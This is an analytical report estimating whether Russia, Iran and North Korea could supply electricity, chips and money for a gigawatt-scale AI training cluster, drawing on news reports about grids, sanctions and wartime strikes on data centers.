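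Russia has a poor record of building large turbines. It long depended on Siemens and General Electric, and in 2017 a state company moved four Siemens turbines to occupied Crimea in breach of the sales contract, which suggests that it had no good Russian substitute. The main Russian candidate, the 110 MW GTD-110M, broke down in testing that year. Two Russian manufacturers have since begun to deliver turbines of about 110 and 170 MW, but only a few a year. An off-grid yardstick site would need 17 to 22 of the smaller model or 11 to 15 of the larger, and operators of existing power stations want the same turbines to replace foreign ones.

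Smaller turbines are more promising. A factory in Perm uses aircraft-engine technology to build 16 and 25 MW units, mostly for gas pipelines. These are about the size of the turbines xAI rented. The site would need 72 to 96 of the 25 MW units, a very large order for a company whose parent also makes engines for military aircraft.

Coal and nuclear plants avoid this problem because Russia makes its own boilers, steam turbines and reactors. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that President Putin has ordered plans for new data centers in Kemerovo and Yakutia, two big coal regions, by the end of 2026. A modern coal plant supplying the yardstick site would burn about 3.6 million metric tons of coal a year, under 2% of what the Kemerovo region mines, but a new plant would take about five years to build.

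### Data centers beside reactors

Gennady Krasnikov, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, calls the technology for powering data centers one of Russia's competitive advantages in nuclear energy, according to RIA Novosti's *Глава РАН назвал преимущество России в энергоснабжении для ЦОД и ИИ* (2026). The state nuclear company Rosatom runs a data center designed for about 48 MW beside its Kalinin nuclear plant, northwest of Moscow. Sberbank's data center at Balakovo, on the Volga, which Reuters describes as the biggest in Russia, also draws on a nearby nuclear plant.

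Rosatom is still working out how to place large data centers at its plants and has not yet settled on any data-center site of close to a gigawatt. It is also developing reactors of 5 to 50 MW for such data centers with the nuclear university MEPhI (ServerNews, *МИФИ и «Росатом» разработают малые ядерные реакторы для дата-центров*, 2026). The yardstick site would need 28 of the 50 MW reactors.

A full-size reactor would fit better but takes many years to build. Construction of the second new unit at Kursk began in April 2019 and is not finished. To get power sooner, Russia would have to assign an existing reactor to the data center and find other power for the customers it now supplies. Nearly all of Russia's reactors are west of the Urals, where demand is highest and Ukrainian drones can reach them.

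### Drone strikes

In October 2026 Ukraine began attacking Russian data centers, after Russia struck Ukrainian ones. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists five hits in eleven days: Yandex's centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, Sberbank's in Balakovo, and one in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the Sasovo and Vladimir centers went completely offline.

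The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimates that the damaged sites had about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, which would be roughly 200 MW. Most services are back, but full repairs could take up to six months.

The damage to the AI machines is disputed. Computing specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that all three Yandex supercomputers had probably been badly damaged. Yandex cools its halls with filtered outside air, so smoke from a fire elsewhere in the building can carry soot onto the circuit boards and short them out. Eleven days later Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has a reason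 to play down the damage, and the specialists had not inspected the machines. Yandex could move its whole fleet within three weeks because the fleet draws only a few megawatts, whereas the owner of a frontier cluster could not move it that quickly.

Russia and Ukraine attack each other's power stations, and Ukrainian strikes on refineries have caused a fuel crisis in Russia. If the grid failed, the backup diesel generators at a 1.4 GW site would burn about 8 million liters a day.

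Kemerovo is more than 3,000 km from Ukraine, so data centers there would be harder to attack, though not completely safe. In June 2025 Ukraine hit an air base in the Irkutsk region with drones launched from trucks nearby. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, wants to put new data centers underground, including in old coal mines. The analyst Eldar Murtazin, quoted by Trapnell, estimates that this would cost two to five times as much as building on the surface. If that multiple applied only to the $12 billion spent on buildings, land and utility works for a gigawatt site, building underground would add $12 to $48 billion.

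### Borrowing at 14%

TechCentral.ie reports that 38 data-center projects in Russia, worth 168.6 billion rubles (about €2 billion), were suspended over three years, though its headline says that Russia shut down 38 data centers. The analyst Stanislav Mirin blames interest rates for much of the trouble among commercial providers. The central bank's rate had fallen from 21% to 14.25% by June 2026, but a data center typically takes ten years to earn back its cost, and few can do that while paying such rates.

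The 42 projects still under construction are small relative to Russia's ambitions. They are worth €3.3 billion in total, about a tenth of the price of one frontier cluster. Active construction fell by more than 41% between May 2023 and May 2026.

At 14.25%, interest on $38 billion would be $5.4 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of the servers and network. A state program could avoid the loan. The full price is about 2.8 trillion rubles, or roughly 6% of annual federal spending, and the government could pay it if it treated the cluster as a weapons program. Intermediaries would raise the price, perhaps by a lot.

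### Where the chips would come from

German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in September that difficulty buying modern processors was the biggest reason Russia lags the United States and China in AI. A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, carried in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, found that Russia's yearly imports of AI chips had fallen 84% from their prewar level. Smuggling has not made up the difference, and the number of gray-market servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

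Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Together, the ten would have 9 to 13% of the compute of Colossus 2. At fifty smuggled servers a year, with eight chips each, filling one supercomputer would take at least 25 years.

Sberbank is therefore negotiating with Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and has large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, uses roughly 1 kW of IT power, a 1 GW site would need more chips than Huawei's target for the year. Chinese chips also run different software from Nvidia's, and Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, considers dependence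 on Nvidia's software a bigger problem than the chips.

Russian chipmakers will not fill the gap soon. They hope to produce 28-nanometer chips by 2030, a stage the leading Taiwanese factories reached in 2011.

### Selling Siberian computing to China

If Russia cannot fill data centers for itself, it could sell the space and power to Chinese companies. Aris describes China as already signed up, but the details he gives are weaker. Alibaba and Tencent are "reported to be exploring" Russian cloud services. Chinese carmakers have raised their spending on Russian cloud services thirteenfold, but Russian law requires them to store Russian customers' data in the country, so the increase is weak evidence of demand for AI training in Siberia.

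Aris calculates that electricity for a 10 MW server farm costs about $475,000 a month in Siberia and over $1.1 million in Shanghai, a difference of about $7.5 million a year. At Epoch AI's rate, AI servers and network for 10 MW cost about $52 million a year over a five-year life. The electricity saving equals about 14% of that, and to get it the customer would have to accept sanctions and the risk of drone attacks and seizure by Russia. Inner Mongolia is a better comparison than Shanghai, because a Chinese company looking for cheap power and cold air can build there, as Huawei did at Horinger.

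A Siberian operator also cannot legally get the Nvidia chips that draw Chinese companies to Malaysia. Chinese customers would have to bring Chinese chips, which are scarce in China, and a company with business in the West would risk American sanctions. Some Russian proposals depend on Chinese help. MWS, a Russian cloud company, suggested using Chinese partners' resources to build data centers in Siberia and the Far East.

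Most of the large projects are still only plans.

| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom's data center at the Kalinin plant | about 48 MW | Operating |
| Sberbank's Balakovo site | largest in Russia | Hit in October; supercomputer due in 2027 |
| Large sites at other nuclear plants | not announced | Under study |
| Reactors for data centers | 5–50 MW each | In development |
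| Kemerovo and Yakutia program | not announced | Plans due by the end of the year |
| East Siberian network | several sites of up to 200 MW | Proposal |
| Ten H100 supercomputers | 100,000–150,000 chips | Announced for 2030 |
| Computing for Alibaba and Tencent | not announced | Reported interest |

### Is the problem only one of timing?

Russian economists and officials often argue that the country has plenty of energy and only has to build the infrastructure in time. In the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), for example, Chernovol, a researcher there, says that Russia's gas and coal make a fuel shortage much less likely than in countries that import liquefied gas, but that some regions may run short of power unless plants and lines are built in advance.

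Moscow's electricity shortage is local, and the government could probably power a frontier AI cluster beside a Siberian dam by about 2030, or sooner if it took over a smelter's supply. Delays in building power lines and substations would matter a great deal if Russia had a large stock of chips waiting for power, as some American companies did in 2025.

Nebius, a Dutch company that Yandex's founder set up, won a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, cites the company as proof that Russian technology firms do better where courts protect property, and argues that a country ruled by a small circle will stagnate technologically. China's AI industry is a strong counterexample to the claim about stagnation. Nebius could also buy Nvidia's chips and borrow abroad, which no company in Russia can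 do, and that is probably enough to explain most of the difference between Nebius and firms in Russia.

If the estimate of 24,000 smuggled chips is right, two of the 30 MW sites that the Energy Ministry says it can connect quickly could power all the AI servers in Russia.

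## Iran: a grid already short of power

Iran, like Russia, has enormous gas reserves and no legal way to buy advanced chips, but unlike Russia it has no electricity to spare. On November 22, 2026, Tavanir, the state electricity company, began rolling power cuts of about two hours every two days, or up to two hours a day in some areas, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*. Powering a frontier cluster would mean taking electricity from people and factories that already go without it for part of the week.

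### Why a country full of gas has blackouts

About 130 thermal plants, which burn fuel, produce more than 95% of Iran's electricity. Natural gas alone accounts for about 86%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock*. Many of the plants are old. Umud Shokri, an energy specialist writing for the Stimson Center in 2025, puts their efficiency below 40%, compared with more than 60% for the best combined-cycle plants. Power lines lose up to 13% of what the plants produce.

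Power plants run short of fuel in winter because homes burn so much gas for heating. Some plants have to switch to heavy fuel oil, which the authorities try to restrict because it pollutes the air. The war with the United States and Israel has made the shortage much worse. Shafaq News' *Iraq power sector faces risks as Iran gas output falls by one-third* (2026) quotes a member of parliament's energy committee as saying in May that strikes on the South Pars gas field had cut Iran's production capacity by nearly a third. Iran was still struggling to restore the damaged gas-processing plants in late November, according to The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026). The government has warned that the gas shortage could reach 430 million cubic meters a day this winter.

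In summer, Iran has too few power plants to meet demand. Air conditioning pushes demand to its yearly peak when drought has left little water behind the dams. Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London, reported in March 2026 that hydroelectric plants make up 13.4% of official capacity but produce less than 5% of output.

Subsidized prices encourage waste and leave little money for new plants. Shokri reports that consumption grows by 7% a year and generation by only 2%. Sanctions also make spare parts hard to buy and cut the oil income that would pay for them, but they are only part of the explanation, because the government sets the prices itself.

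### Does the 2026 deficit already count the war damage?

In June 2026 the research center of Iran's parliament forecast a peak deficit of 13,640 MW for the coming summer, with supply of at most 68,420 MW and demand above 81,000 MW, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026). Others give higher figures, including the head of the power plant association, who estimated 25,000 MW for 2026, according to European Business Magazine's *The Iran Power Crisis Is Getting Worse Faster Than Markets Realise*. The research center's estimate is easier to check because it includes figures for supply and demand.

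Strikes between February 28 and April 7 damaged power plants with a combined capacity of 7,000 MW, Tavanir told the Azerbaijani news agency Trend in June. Crews had restored 2,500 MW by then, leaving 4,500 MW out of service. In July Tavanir put the loss at about 4,200 MW, and newspapers were still using that figure in late November, so either repairs have been slow or nobody has updated the number.

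CTech's *Heat, war and Trump's threats push Iran toward an electricity crisis* treats the 4,200 MW as a loss on top of the 13,640 MW deficit. That would reduce supply to about 64,200 MW and raise the deficit to about 17,800 MW.

This is probably double counting. The research center published its forecast two months after the April ceasefire and called it a "realistic scenario", so it is unlikely to have included plants known to be out of service. Iran International also describes the deficit as deepened by war damage, though it does not say explicitly that the forecast excludes the damaged plants.

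However, the forecast deficit is about 1,100 MW smaller than the one for 2025. If supply had already fallen by 4,200 MW, new plants and lower demand must have made up about 5,300 MW in a single year. Some of that is plausible, since Iran has been adding solar panels and the war has closed large factories. The Mobarakeh steelworks alone used about 2,000 MW before damage halted it, according to UDLAP's *Iranians suffer from power blackouts during war and heatwave*. But the bombed petrochemical complex at Mahshahr, which used to supply the grid, now draws from it.

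The deficit was therefore most likely about 13.6 GW, with 17.8 GW as a reasonable upper bound. Actual demand passed 75.5 GW during the mid-July heat wave, which implies a deficit of about 7 GW that week if the supply forecast was right.

### What one frontier cluster would take

The yardstick site draws 1.4 GW. The table also includes a site that would need about 3.3 GW to match Colossus 2 with chips like Huawei's.

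| | Forecast already counts the strikes | Forecast leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Supply at the summer peak | 68.4 GW | 64.2 GW |
| Deficit | 13.6 GW | 17.8 GW |
| Yardstick site, share of supply | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Yardstick site, increase in deficit | 10% | 8% |
| Site with chips like Huawei's, increase in deficit | 24% | 18% |

The yardstick site would take about 2% of peak supply and widen the deficit by about a tenth, however the forecast treats the strikes.

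Iran's government already rations far larger amounts. In May 2025 it ordered heavy industry to cut its electricity use by 90%. In July 2026 many factories had restrictions two days a week, and government offices in Tehran had to use 30% less during working hours and 70% less after closing. But in 2025 a government spokeswoman said households were losing power too because there would be "nothing called production" if industry alone bore the cuts, according to S&P Global's *Iran prioritizes underdeveloped solar power amid escalating energy crisis* (2025).

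Iran's average load in 2024 was about 41 GW, and the yardstick site would draw about 1 GW on average, or 2.4% of that. A two-hour cut every two days removes power about 4% of the time. By a rough calculation, if every customer shared the burden, household cuts would have to grow from two hours to a little over three. They would probably have to grow more, because people run washing machines and refill water tanks when the power returns.

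The government could also reassign a large customer's electricity to a cluster, as Russia could with a Siberian smelter's. The substation and lines at the Mobarakeh steelworks already carried more power than the yardstick site needs, so a cluster built next to the steelworks could avoid waiting years for new ones. Iran would lose some steel production for as long as the cluster ran.

On-site generation would help less than it did in Memphis. Iran has an advantage over most sanctioned countries because the Iranian company MAPNA builds large gas turbines based on a Siemens design. But the turbines would burn gas that other power stations are already short of. At 35% efficiency, the yardstick site would need about 6.6 million cubic meters of gas a day, or 1.5% of the worst deficit the government expects this winter. The government could supply that gas by rationing other users, as it could with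 electricity.

Repairing the grid would be a better way to free the power. Losses of 13% on a 41 GW load are about 5 GW, nearly four times what the site needs. But repairs require transformers and cable that Iran has trouble importing, and the strikes damaged about 2,000 grid installations that need the same equipment.

A cluster would also be hard to run on such a grid. A utility that is already cutting power to customers has no reserve to absorb the sudden load swings of a training run, so the site would need large batteries. Its cooling load would peak in weeks like mid-July, when the temperature averaged around 41°C.

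A government willing to ration other users' electricity could probably power one frontier cluster, but the rationing would cause blackouts and job losses. One member of parliament said in November that electricity shortages had already put 600,000 people out of work in six months. That figure is hard to check, but it indicates the political risk.

### Crypto mining as a test

Cryptocurrency mining in Iran may already use as much power as a frontier AI cluster. Miners earn digital coins by running specialized computers day and night, and Iran's subsidized power makes this profitable even on old machines. In May 2021, after blackouts in several major cities, the government banned mining for four months (Sykes, 2021, *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*). Four years later, Tavanir estimated that miners were using close to 2,000 MW, about 5% of the country's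 electricity, and causing 15 to 20% of the power deficit (Coinspeaker, 2025, *Iranian Government Slams Crypto Mining for 15-20% of Power Deficit Crisis*).

Tavanir's main evidence comes from June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war and the internet went down across Iran. The company said electricity use fell by 2,400 MW during the shutdown because more than 900,000 illegal mining machines stopped working.

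Part of this claim is plausible. A mining machine has to exchange data with the network every few minutes, so a full internet shutdown would stop it from earning. The two figures are consistent, since 2,400 MW across 900,000 machines is about 2.7 kW each, and a modern machine draws about 3 kW. Damaged power lines do not explain the drop. After the war, Tavanir put the damage at about $21 million and said that the grid had come through with no outage, according to Iran Daily's *Electric utility*. By March 2025 the authorities had seized more than 240,000 machines, which at 2.7 kW each would draw about 650 MW, so illegal mining was clearly a large load even if Tavanir exaggerated it.

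But the war also reduced demand, because businesses closed and many people left Tehran. The Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* dates the near-total shutdown from the afternoon of Wednesday, June 18, to the early hours of Saturday, June 21. That period includes the Iranian weekend, when offices close and electricity use falls. Tavanir did not publish a comparison with an ordinary weekend, and it may have calculated the number of machines from the drop in demand instead of counting them. The company also has an interest in blaming illegal miners for blackouts that its own plants and lines cause.

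Some people have looked for confirmation in Bitcoin's hashrate, a measure of the computing done by miners worldwide, but it is weak evidence. The hashrate fell by 27.9% after the United States bombed Iran's Fordow nuclear site on June 22, according to *Why did Bitcoin hashrate plummet after the U.S. attacked Iran's nuclear facility?*. Miners worldwide use very roughly 20 GW, so a fall of that size would correspond to more than 5 GW, over twice what Tavanir attributes to Iran. The drop also came after Iran had restored some of its internet service. Short-term changes in the hashrate are unreliable, as the consulting firm Blocksbridge pointed out at the time.

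The 2,400 MW figure is best treated as an upper limit. The true mining load was probably between 650 MW and 2,000 MW, comparable to the 1.4 GW of the yardstick site. Iran's grid may therefore have been supplying miners with about as much power as a frontier cluster uses, while the government was trying to disconnect them.

The government has had little success in stopping illegal crypto mining. Tavanir offers rewards of up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300, for tips. In June 2026 a deputy energy minister was still complaining about the strain on the grid, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). A campaign against all illegal electricity use had removed only 118 MW by July.

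Official protection could explain some of this failure. Licensed miners pay high tariffs, so many people mine illegally in homes, mosques and schools, where power is cheap or free. Some organizations linked to the government reportedly do the same, though the source, an account of Bitcoin's hashrate, does not name them. The state also benefits from cryptocurrency. In 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Nobitex, Iran's largest crypto exchange, accusing it of helping to process hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of the armed forces. None of this proves that officials shield large mines from power cuts, and nobody has published a figure for how much electricity protected miners use.

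Cryptocurrency mining is an imperfect model for a data center because it is spread out. Hundreds of thousands of machines can plug into ordinary sockets, and no one has to build a substation for them. A frontier cluster would need all of its power in one place.

### AI plans, money and chips

Iran wants to be among the world's top ten AI powers by 2032 and to earn 12% of its economic output from AI. Officials have spoken of investing $20 billion but have set aside $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $115 million would pay for about 3 MW of IT power, and the full $20 billion would pay for about half a frontier cluster.

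Iranian companies buy Nvidia hardware on the gray market at about three times the world price because Nvidia cannot sell to them. If that markup applied to all servers and network equipment, a gigawatt of data-center capacity would cost about $90 billion, and the $115 million would buy little more than 1 MW.

The government's main project is a national AI platform, a set of models and services that would run inside Iran. Iran International (2025) reported that Vice President Hossein Afshin presented it in March 2025 and promised a final version a year later. He also promised a national "GPU farm", a data center filled with AI chips. In the summer of 2025 he said the equipment had arrived and all the chips would be running by late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. He did not give their number or type.

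Iran's AI chips are probably few and old. The technology analyst Mohammed Soliman told The National that Iran could smuggle "small batches of legacy chips" but would never catch up with the Gulf states, which buy Nvidia's newer models directly. Soliman and the Iranian analyst Navid Kamali both see electricity as a major obstacle. Kamali (2024), in *Iran's energy shortages 'threat' to national security, technology development*, called the power deficit a fundamental threat to the country's technology.

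Iran's AI program is still too small, though, for the shortage to matter much. The 118 MW that Tavanir recovered from illegal users could supply about 84 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. That would run about 100,000 H100e with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 40,000 with chips like Huawei's. Iran almost certainly has far fewer than 40,000.

Smuggling may also get harder. Many of the foreign parts in Iran's weapons have come through the United Arab Emirates, and CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* argues that this route is unlikely to last after the war. The most likely substitutes are routes through Pakistan or across the Caspian Sea, and direct purchases from China. Chinese companies could sell Iran their own AI chips, but those chips are scarce in China.

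Iran's military can benefit considerably from AI without a frontier cluster. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) finds that AI's clearest wartime benefit was in propaganda, followed by faster hacking. Iranian hackers have used Google's Gemini to write malicious software and OpenAI's ChatGPT for research and translation, so the computing took place in American data centers. Russian facial recognition software runs on much smaller machines than a training cluster. These uses weaken the case for spending tens of billions of dollars on a domestic data center, at least until foreign companies get better at blocking Iranian users.

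### A single site under air attack

American and Israeli aircraft have already destroyed some of Iran's computing. On April 6, 2026, a strike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, the country's leading engineering school. The university's president wrote that the strike destroyed servers and several decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology (2026)). The center supported the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), and its staff had spent two years training Persian-language models. A student who worked there told Hearst that most of the equipment was gone (*How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, 2026).

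Israel said it was attacking military facilities inside universities, while the student said the center had no military role. Such a dispute would be harder to settle over a frontier cluster, because a government that had rationed its people's electricity to build one would almost certainly let its armed forces use it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that attacking a data center that serves both civilian and military users can make strategic sense.

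Early in the war, the United States and Israel also struck two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Noon Post. In March, an attack hit the data center of Bank Sepah, which reportedly pays the Guard's salaries, according to w.media's *Bank data center targeted in Iran* (2026). This may be one of the two Tehran sites. Iran has also targeted data centers, striking Amazon's in the Gulf.

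Iran's power grid is much harder to knock out. Its largest plant, Damavand, covers about 200 hectares and has 3.7% of the country's generating capacity. Destroying it completely would be difficult and would not black out the country. More than five weeks of bombing damaged 7,000 MW of plants, about 7% of installed capacity, and Tavanir restored over a third of that within two months.

A frontier cluster has no such redundancy because its chips, cooling equipment and main transformers would all sit on one site. Construction would take a year or two even at the speed of Colossus 2, so Iran's opponents could attack the cluster before it trained any models. Burying the halls would not hide the equipment that releases 1.4 GW of heat, and the United States bombed Iran's Fordow nuclear site even though it was buried.

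Dividing the chips among many small halls would reduce the risk if foreign intelligence services did not find the halls. It would also suit the grid, since an existing substation can supply a few megawatts. But the government would have to accept slower training and much smaller models, or find a way to link the halls.

Iran can repair a power plant and draw on others in the meantime, but to replace a destroyed cluster it would have to smuggle in all the chips again at three times the price.

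## North Korea: a very small power supply

North Korea generates as much electricity in a year as Iran uses in 26 days. One frontier cluster would take a third of North Korea's supply, while in Iran, which is also short of electricity, it would widen the summer deficit by about a tenth.

### How much electricity there is

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so every figure is an outside estimate. South Korea's statistics agency estimated that the North generated 25.3 TWh in 2024, or 4.2% of the South's total, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage*. The CIA World Factbook gives about 22.4 TWh a year and an installed capacity of 8.357 GW, according to NK Insider's *2026: In a world hungrier than ever for electricity* (2026).

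The two generation figures may describe different years, and output depends heavily on rain. The South Korean central bank's estimates, reproduced in Hyundai Research Institute's *2025년 북한 경제 평가 및 시사점* (2026), show that the electricity, gas and water sector shrank by 12.7% in 2015, a drought year, and grew by 22.3% in 2016. The sector shrank by 0.4% in 2025, according to NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth*, so generation is probably still around 25 TWh.

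Capacity estimates vary more. The online catalog nrgmap lists 31 plants totaling 9.2 GW, while Inzonex's *Power plants in North Korea* lists 36 totaling 12.3 GW. Inzonex counts three nuclear plants, although no North Korean reactor yet supplies a meaningful amount of power. Coal makes up 59% of capacity in nrgmap, but the South Korean government estimates that about 60% is hydropower, according to *Beyond Pyongyang*, a study from 38 North, a Washington-based website that follows North Korea. Catalogs of large plants probably miss many small dams.

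The CIA's 8.4 GW is the most plausible estimate of total capacity, but it is a poor guide to usable supply. Generating 25.3 TWh over a year means an average output of 2.9 GW, about a third of capacity.

### What one frontier cluster would take

8.6 TWh ÷ 25.3 TWh ≈ 34%

The CIA puts North Korea's generation at 25.3 TWh, and the yardstick site would use 38% of it. The CIA also estimates that 18.3% of the electricity is lost in transmission, which leaves only about 21 TWh for users. The site would need over 40% of that. A site matching Colossus 2 with chips like Huawei's would use 20 TWh, nearly 80% of the country's generation.

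The grid could not handle such a load even if the government accepted the blackouts. The sudden 500 MW swings of a large training run equal a sixth of North Korea's average output, and without very large batteries they would probably bring down the whole network.

North Korea also could not afford the site. Its national income in 2025 was 48.5 trillion South Korean won, or about $34 billion, so a $38 billion cluster would cost more than a year of national income.

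### Old coal plants and unreliable dams

The largest plant that nrgmap lists is the Pukchang coal station, which opened in 1976 and has a nominal capacity of 1,600 MW. The yardstick site would need almost all of that, even if a fifty-year-old plant could run at full power, which is unlikely. According to 38 North, North Korea has built no new coal stations in the past decade and has invested little or nothing in expanding the old ones. Thermal generation and coal output both fell in 2025.

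Hydropower produces most of the electricity, but the rivers run low in winter and spring. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes a poorly connected national grid that has trouble moving the power. Daily NK, a Seoul outlet with anonymous sources inside North Korea, reported that some stations on tributaries of the Yalu River had not recovered from the record 2024 floods by 2025. A satellite study of the main hydroelectric plants, published by the South Korean state institute KDI (2026), also points to persistent operating limits.

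New supply is arriving slowly. Three stations of the Tanchon hydroelectric project opened in May 2026 after years of delays. A solar farm at Haeju, which took six months to build, is the country's largest at 10 MW, according to 38 North's *North Korea Sees a New Solar Power Push*. If its panels average 15% of their peak output, it produces about 13 GWh a year, and the yardstick site would need more than 600 such farms. Wind power is negligible. The Stimson Center's *Wind Energy* cites an estimate of 1.6 MW for the whole country in 2020.

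Demand is growing because the government is building 20 regional factories a year. In a March 2026 speech, Kim Jong Un named electricity and coal as the two sectors struggling most to meet demand. That month Daily NK's *North Korea’s electricity shortage threatens five-year plan targets* (2026) reported that factories in Songchon county, northeast of Pyongyang, were running an average of three hours a day and that many companies were waiting for grid connections. The report relies on one source in the province, though Kim's speech makes it more credible.

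### Who gets the power

The state runs a two-tier grid that serves the military and industry first. Households usually get some power in the morning and perhaps more later in the day, with the most going to Pyongyang and the least to villages. In provincial towns the statues of the leaders probably stay lit all night. Asiapress's *What appliances do ordinary people use?* (2026), an October survey, found that central Pyongyang and the big resorts were brightly lit while some people in the provinces used their refrigerators as cupboards.

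Pyongyang's electricity supply seems to have improved. 38 North reports that no recent visitor has noticed a blackout there, and that the city was brighter at night in June 2026 than three years earlier. A resident of the Chinese border city of Dandong told NK Insider of constant power cuts in Pyongyang, but that account is secondhand.

Escapees told 38 North that even factories and official buildings, which get priority, often go without the power they need. A data center would therefore need its own line from a power station, plus backup generators.

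### A site of 1, 10 or 100 MW

The sizes in the table are facility power. The estimates use the same PUE, average load and cost per gigawatt as the yardstick site.

| Site | IT power | H100e, chips as efficient as Colossus 2's | H100e, chips like Huawei's | Share of yearly generation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.7 MW | 840 | 340 | 0.02% | $27 million |
| 10 MW | 7 MW | 8,400 | 3,400 | 0.2% | $270 million |
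| 100 MW | 71 MW | 84,000 | 34,000 | 2.4% | $2.7 billion |
| Yardstick, 1.4 GW | 1,000 MW | 1.2 million | 480,000 | 34% | $38 billion |

No published source says what size of data center North Korea could supply, so what follows is inference.

The state could almost certainly run a 1 MW site. It could very probably also run a 10 MW site with little effect on other users, provided the site had its own line and enough diesel for outages.

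A 100 MW site is possible but would be a national project. The Huichon hydroelectric station was designed to produce 300 MW, which 38 North's *North Korea's Hydroelectric Power* (2019) describes as enough for all of Pyongyang. If Huichon runs at the national average of about a third of capacity, it produces roughly 100 MW, and the data center would use 70 MW of that. In the dry months, the data center might need the station's entire output. Running it on diesel for a week would burn about 25,000 barrels, or 5% of the refined oil that United Nations sanctions allow North Korea to import in a year, though the country probably gets more than that limit from Russia.

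North Korea exported $24.3 million worth of electricity to China in 2025, according to Hyundai Research Institute. At an assumed price of 4 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 400 to 600 GWh, compared with the 613 GWh that a 100 MW site would use in a year. Redirecting these exports could supply most of the site's electricity without taking power from anyone at home, if the border dams that presumably produce it could deliver it year-round. The state would lose about $24 million a year in foreign currency, a small sum compared with the site's $2.7 billion cost.

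### The AI work that is known

In November 2026 North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. It is apparently the country's first, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which cites 38 North. *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers at Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company developed it. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an on-screen notice tells users not to ask about social or political matters.

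None of these reports gives the model's size, the chips it runs on or their location. A chatbot for a university or an exhibition could run on a single server with eight chips, which draws about 10 kW. The developers may also have adapted a model that a Chinese company released for free, which would take far less computing than training one from scratch. Both points are guesses, but the chatbot could have been built and run without a large data center, so it is not evidence of one.

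There is also no reliable public count of the country's AI chips. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution bars all countries from selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, which includes servers, transformers and turbines as well as chips. Smugglers can get around this on a small scale, but even the gray-market purchases of Russia, a far larger buyer, had fallen to dozens of servers a year in 2026. At fifty servers a year, with eight chips each, North Korea would need about 20 years to fill the 10 MW site. It would probably run out of chips well before it ran out of power for them.

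The price of a mid-sized site is less of an obstacle than the size of North Korea's economy suggests. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and Harrison Dupré describes a later theft from Binance as possibly the most lucrative in history. Hyundai Research Institute cites a South Korean estimate that North Korea earned 28.7 trillion won, about $20 billion, from supplying Russia's war, nearly all of it for ammunition. But Russia probably pays partly in oil, food and weapons, which North Korea could not use to pay chip smugglers.

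North Korean hackers use computing abroad. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe, partly by abusing the AI coding assistants on its victims' machines. Those assistants typically run in foreign data centers, so the attacks use almost no North Korean electricity. The state could also rent servers in China or Russia through a front company. Training a model that way would be cheaper than building a site at home, but there seems to be no public evidence that the state has done so.

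### The nuclear program as a precedent

North Korea built nuclear weapons while much of its population lacked reliable electricity. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR)* (Ha, Hwang and Koh, 2024) reports that Kim called for an "exponential" increase in warheads in December 2022, and the shortages have not changed that policy. The program shows that the country's leaders will protect a favored project for decades, despite sanctions and the hardship it causes everyone else. If AI mattered as much to them, a 10 MW site would be easy to protect, and even a 100 MW site might be.

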